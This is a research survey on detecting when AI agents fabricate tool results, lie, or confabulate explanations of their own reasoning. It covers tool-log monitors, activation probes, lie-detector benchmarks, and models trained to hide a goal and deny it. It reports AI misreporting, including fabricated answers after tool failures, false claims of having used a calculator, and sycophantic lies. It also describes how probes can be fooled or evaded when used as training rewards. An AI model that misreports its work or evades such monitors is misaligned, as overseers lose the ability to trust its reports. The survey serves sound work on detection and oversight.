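The software that runs the tools can log every call with its parameters and result. If an agent says that it checked the weather and the log contains no such call, the claim is false. A probe that reads the model's activations could at most indicate this with some probability, and when false reports are rare, even a small error rate can make most of its alarms false. For example, if a probe caught every false report and wrongly flagged 1% of true ones, about 85% of its alarms would be false at the 0.18% rate of false reports that Anthropic measured.

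Checking answers against a log still requires a carefully chosen rule. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. Without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 56% of all tasks wrong, but only 24% of the 62 answers the monitor withheld were for those tasks. One reason was that the rule also counted list numbering and parts of dates.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a more careful monitor. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made a tool fail in each of 2,100 runs. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and between 19% and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models.

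An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. In the final version, code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. A language model then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. The agent may revise its answer once after a veto. The monitor, together with a second model that gave advice after errors, lowered the rate of fabricated answers to 10.8% and raised the rate of correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

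The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data without an error message. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. Agents gave such wrong answers in 38.3% of the runs with partial data. The full monitor reduced this to 32.1%. Without the language model's check for a changed question, the code checks didn't reduce it.

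Kaynar and colleagues count these answers as fabrications, but the agent in this example was right about where its numbers came from. It added up the numbers the tool gave it, and its answer matches the log. However, it mistook half a table for the whole table. A checker needs information from outside the logged result to catch that mistake, such as how many rows the table should have.

Agents can sometimes detect the problem themselves. Removing the step in which agents reason before acting raised the rate of fabricated answers on partial data from 38% to 52%. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication after visible errors, but not on partial data, where they had no sign that they were inventing anything.

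Logs also can't verify claims about work done without a tool. If an agent says it read a contract carefully and found no termination clause, the log can show that it opened the file. A grounding checker would have to check whether the file contains such a clause, and tool logs don't record how carefully the agent read it.

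## Detecting lies and confabulations

When an agent falsely says it read a contract carefully, its activations may represent that it only searched the file for one word. Or the agent may have written the sentence because such reports usually contain one like it, without representing what it actually did. A detector that looks for a concealed truth can only catch the first kind of false report.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, use a common definition of lying, in which a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be whatever it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. A confabulation isn't a lie on this definition, and neither are most mistakes about sources:

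| Failure | What the model represents | Example | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The truth, while it says something else | It denies knowing an answer that it gives correctly when asked neutrally | Activations that indicate the true answer, or that the statement is false |
| Confabulation | No stored answer | It names a sport for a person it has no information about | Activations that mark the name as unfamiliar or the answer as a guess |
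| Source error | An answer that may be true, with the wrong origin | It writes "your document states" before a date it recalled from training | Activations that separate copying from recall |

Some false answers don't fit any of these rows. A model that learned a common misconception in training states it the same way it states facts, and only outside evidence can show that it is wrong.

A perfect probe for whether a model represents a statement as false would flag the lie. It would miss the confabulation, because the model has no representation of which sport the person plays. In the answer that cites the wrong source, the date is correct, so the probe would flag that answer only if it were applied to the claim about the document separately from the date.

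### Known and unknown names

To avoid confabulating, a model needs some sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at the last token of each name into features, and scored every feature:

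separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

The reverse difference picks out features for known names. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that scored well on all four kinds of name. One of them activates on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another activates on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

Both features affect what the model does. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could cause a confabulation. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but the model with the strengthened feature made up an answer.

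These interventions were around twice the length of the activation vector they changed, so the model was far from its normal state. In a gentler test that supports the same conclusion, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which was not trained to decline questions. Assistant training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals. The unknown-name feature also reduces the attention of the heads that normally retrieve facts about a named entity, so it interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

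*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an approximate copy of the model made of interpretable features. The user-assistant conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. Gemma's circuit for reporting injected thoughts similarly defaults to "no" unless other features switch that default off.

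When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it was sorry but had no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it instead named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features while asking about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The circuit may also explain how a model can confabulate without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had apparently recognised the name and therefore treated the answer as known.

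This account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But if the account is roughly right, a detector that reads name familiarity would miss errors like the one about Karpathy, because familiarity caused that error.

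Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The low rates show that strong models can avoid frequent guessing. They don't prove that those models have a better sense of what they know, because a model that declined nearly every question would also have a low rate.

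### Probes for invented details

A long answer can mix real and invented details, so a useful detector has to identify which ones to doubt. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this while the model writes. They had models answer questions at length and asked Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, to mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. A linear probe then used activations near the end of the network to estimate the probability that each token belonged to an invented detail.

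The labels cover whole phrases, but often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The training therefore also used the highest token score in each phrase, so that one high-scoring token was enough to flag an invented detail, while every token in a supported detail had to score low.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Training a small set of additional weights inside the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, the best-known alternative, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It scored 0.71 and needs far more computation.

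The labels were unreliable. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 42 of 50 details (84%). When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It also counted details as invented when the search found too little information to decide. The probe may therefore have learned partly to flag obscure details, including real ones.

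Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models. This makes them more practical, but it also shows that they don't need any trace of the model having invented the text. A model that only reads "Jonathan M. Madero" in a legal summary can represent the name as unfamiliar or out of place. Such a probe responds to the content rather than its origin, as does the grounding probe of O'Neill and colleagues, which is also applied to other models' text.

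Other detectors have done worse in independent comparisons. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested methods that use internal states, to separate real detection from accidents of benchmark design. Five of them, including MIND, HaloScope and HalluShift, were near chance on every dataset. Only two approaches were consistently better than chance on both TruthfulQA and HaluBench, and the stronger of these scored 0.73 on TruthfulQA. The models gave about the same probabilities to the words in their hallucinations as to those in their grounded answers, so these probabilities were almost useless for detection, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 on two datasets.

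### What a lie detector learns

Researchers can't rely on models to lie on their own, so they train most lie detectors on lies, or intentions to lie, that they induce. In an influential 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then given the same true statement. A probe is trained to identify from the model's activations which instruction it received. The training data leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe can't rely on whether a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" turns out to be true.

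Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

A more basic problem is that the probe learns to recognise an instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often a detector of the instruction alone would agree with the label "the model lied", if honest and deceptive instructions are equally common:

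agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 95% of the time when told to deceive, agreement is ½ × (0.98 + 0.95), or 96.5%. The detector would appear highly accurate without containing any information about lying. In one control, the researchers inserted responses that stated no answer, so none could be a lie, and probes still distinguished the two instructions.

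The wording of the instructions matters more in this design than any other choice tested. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Instruction wording explained 70.6% of the variation in their scores, while the layer, the facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. Across ten datasets, the original wording had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative reached 0.72. Picking the best wording for each dataset gave 0.80, but this is a ceiling because the researchers chose each wording by its score on the test data.

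Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it is worried about and train a probe for that kind. This is sensible if the kind is known in advance, but a new model's hidden lies may be of a kind no one has prepared for.

### Truth or obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared each character's false answer with the ordinary assistant's true one. A probe could do well here by recognising the character's system prompt. They therefore also placed both answers after the same prompt, so that only the answers differed.

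Another test compared true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. For example, when the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the answers were "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table shows some of the probes' AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

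| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus false answers given on instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

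The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising, because they trained it on cases where obeying meant giving the false answer. Its result with the character prompts is more informative, because its training data included no characters. The researchers think there are probably many more misleading cues, and that these might make their own probe fail. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes was nearly perfect on three tests for such cues but scored 0.17 with the shared character prompt.

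These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues measure truth by what the default assistant would say, so they count a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther on request and says the Earth is flat. That definition may suit someone who wants to protect users from false information, but someone looking for intent to deceive would not want the probe to flag this role-play.

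### Is there a general direction for truth?

The failures could mean that models have no general representation of truth, or that a probe trained on one kind of falsehood doesn't find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained separate probes on statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within fiction or as a matter of ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies.

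In those examples, a user claims expertise and states an answer, and the model drops its own earlier answer to agree. A probe trained on every kind of falsehood did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. So a single direction works for all of them, even though a probe trained only on facts doesn't find it.

The cosine similarity between two probes can be a misleading guide to whether they have anything in common. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the directions for hallucinations in different datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12, and took this as a sign of different types of hallucination. But Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine predicts only moderately well whether a probe will work on another dataset (R² = 0.56). It gives thousands of dimensions in which the activations hardly vary the same weight as the others.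 When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations vary along it, the prediction was nearly perfect (R² = 0.98).

Models seem to encode the general truth direction more than they use it. Steering along the directions for particular kinds of truth made models more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made them slightly worse. A monitor could still read the general direction, but changing it may not make a model more truthful.

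### The same words, honest or not

Lies are hardest to detect when an honest model could have given the same answer word for word. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers by four open models, includes a set of such lies. In this set, models under pressure to avoid harm deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although other tests show that they do know them. The benchmark's linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, so it mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

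Nearly all the lies are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues removed this wording shortcut by comparing only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer."

They then built a detector that uses no examples of lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denials into the model's turn after each. The "knowledge direction" is

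d = (average activations after answerable questions) − (average activations after unanswerable questions)

The replies are identical, so their wording can't explain the difference. The direction separated false denials from honest ones clearly in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. However, the two sets of questions differed in topic and form, and a classifier given only the questions could tell them apart 95% of the time. With more closely matched questions, which a classifier could tell apart 86% of the time, a direction built the same way still met all 11 criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

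This detector combines a signal about the model's knowledge with the model's denial of that knowledge, so it suits lies about knowledge but would not help with lies such as a false account of a trade. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught even half of the lies in any model.

### Models trained to lie

Lies that a model tells on instruction may differ from lies it has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both kinds. They first tested prompted lies on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of these models treats every user as a woman. When it translates a sentence into French, it uses feminine endings and explains in its private reasoning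 that this is because of the user's gender. When asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

The detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, which is 0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied.

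Lie-detection tests are hard to interpret without confirming what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and it may instead have learned a reflex or changed its view. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models from earlier work and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some lie detectors that seemed to fail in earlier tests may therefore have been right that the models weren't lying. But researchers can confirm a belief only if it shows up somewhere, so tests that require this confirmation leave out the best-hidden lies.

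Four months later, larger probes did much better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement the model should be able to identify as false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, so their labels don't depend on which model produced them. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

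In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had been trained to have. With the private reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. The probes of Cooney and colleagues had largely failed in this setting, so their result reflected the limits of the probes available at the time more than a lack of information in the activations.

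However, the two models differ in their training as well as their honesty, so a probe that responded to the goal itself would also separate them. Comparing denials with admissions by the same model would help rule this out, since a lie detector should react only to the denials.

### Few lies, many alarms

Benchmarks usually contain many lies, and ordinary use probably contains few. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies, gives a false alarm on 5% of honest answers, and 2% of all answers are lies. Among 10,000 answers, there are 200 lies and 9,800 honest answers. The detector raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

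180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

With the same detection rate, this share depends heavily on how common lies are:

| Lies among all answers | Alarms correct, 5% false-alarm rate | Alarms correct, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 15% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that used tools under pressure. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

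Long runs make this worse because each turn can raise another false alarm. If the alarms were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one at the 1% threshold, about the same as the chance of catching a deceptive run. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the 18% figure.

Mixing tasks in a test set can also inflate a detector's score. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe for unsupported text had an AUROC of 0.894 across all tasks pooled, but an average of 0.859 within each task. Some tasks contain more hallucinations than others, so recognising the task is enough to raise a probe's score on the pooled data.

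A detector can be useful even if only 27% of its alarms are correct. In the example, an operator who sends the flagged answers to a slower, better check has to examine 670 answers instead of 10,000, but misses 20 lies. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that a detector could justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They judged that well out of reach, and one strong result on a pair of trained models doesn't change that.

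### Explanations that models make up

A model can mislead people without lying if it has no accurate information about where its answer came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced how it reached 95. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another looked up the last digit of the sum from the final digits 6 and 9, and the model combined the two results. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

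Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training gave it circuits that produce correct sums, and it learned explanations by imitating the ones people write. Nothing in training required the explanations to match the circuits. There is no sign that the model represented its real method in a form it could use when answering, so its explanation is a confabulation rather than a lie, like the split-brain patient's reason for choosing the shovel.

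In another example, the model had to work with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It said it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no evidence of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. The model's claim is harder to classify, because it would be a lie if the model internally represented that it had no calculator, but a confabulation if it only produced the phrase that usually comes before such a number.

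When the user suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards from it. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the cosine to match. The written steps looked like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. But when the model needed the square root of 0.64, it did calculate it, and the user's suggestion didn't change the result.

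A truth probe would have trouble here because each step of the school method is correct arithmetic and 95 is the right answer. The false part is the claim that the model did it that way. To detect that, a monitor would have to compare the explanation with the model's actual computation, which researchers can so far do only for selected examples.

### Training models to own up

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the main attempts by several groups to train models directly to give truthful self-reports. In OpenAI's work on "confessions", the model first answers and then writes a separate report on its own behaviour. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward. The trained models' confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. In self-report fine-tuning, models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also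 became more likely to admit hidden goals.

These methods change the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so training for honesty could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are active only when the reporter generates text. Training the reporter therefore can't affect the answers or teach the answering model to hide things from the reporter.

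All these methods can make a model more willing to report what it represents, but they can't by themselves give it information it lacks. Haiku might be perfectly willing to report how it did a sum and still wrongly say that it carried the 1. Training might even teach a model to infer its behaviour from the transcript, as an outside observer would, which works for a visible shortcut but not for a hidden one. The tests with injected concepts, where the evidence isn't in the text, could show whether a model trained to confess has learned to do more than reread the transcript.

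### Should developers train on these signals?

An internal sign that a model is making something up could serve as a training reward, so that the model learns to invent less. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B in *Features as Rewards*. They used some probes to flag details the model had probably made up, then prompted it to keep, retract or correct each one. They used other probes to score its response, and used that score as the reward. They estimated that scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 using a strong language model with web search.

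The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from a change in how the model writes its first draft, 13 from repairing flagged details, and 35 from leaving the repairs in the text, which seems to have made the model more careful in what it wrote next. The untrained model, with the same probes and its repairs left in the text, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

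The argument against such training is that a model can earn the reward either by no longer inventing things or by inventing them in a form that the probe doesn't recognise. If it does the second, developers lose the probe as a monitor and may not notice. The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) depended mostly on whether a response was true but also used irrelevant cues, which the researchers could exploit by writing a response by hand. The tests with fictional characters and square brackets suggest that a model could exploit many probes in a similar way.

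To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues had the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the model being trained could raise its score only by changing its text, not by rearranging its own activations. Afterwards, the probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original, and the trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't just become vague. The researchers accept that longer training might still teach it to evade the probes.

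The case for training on internal signals is much stronger for hallucinations than for lies, because developers can check for invented facts without relying on the probe. They can search the web for a sample of the details and see whether the error rate fell. With a hidden goal, there may be no outside record to consult, and a model that had learned to evade the probe would look the same as an honest one. To check for lies, developers could keep some probes out of training, though a model that learns to evade one probe may also evade others that rely on the same cues.
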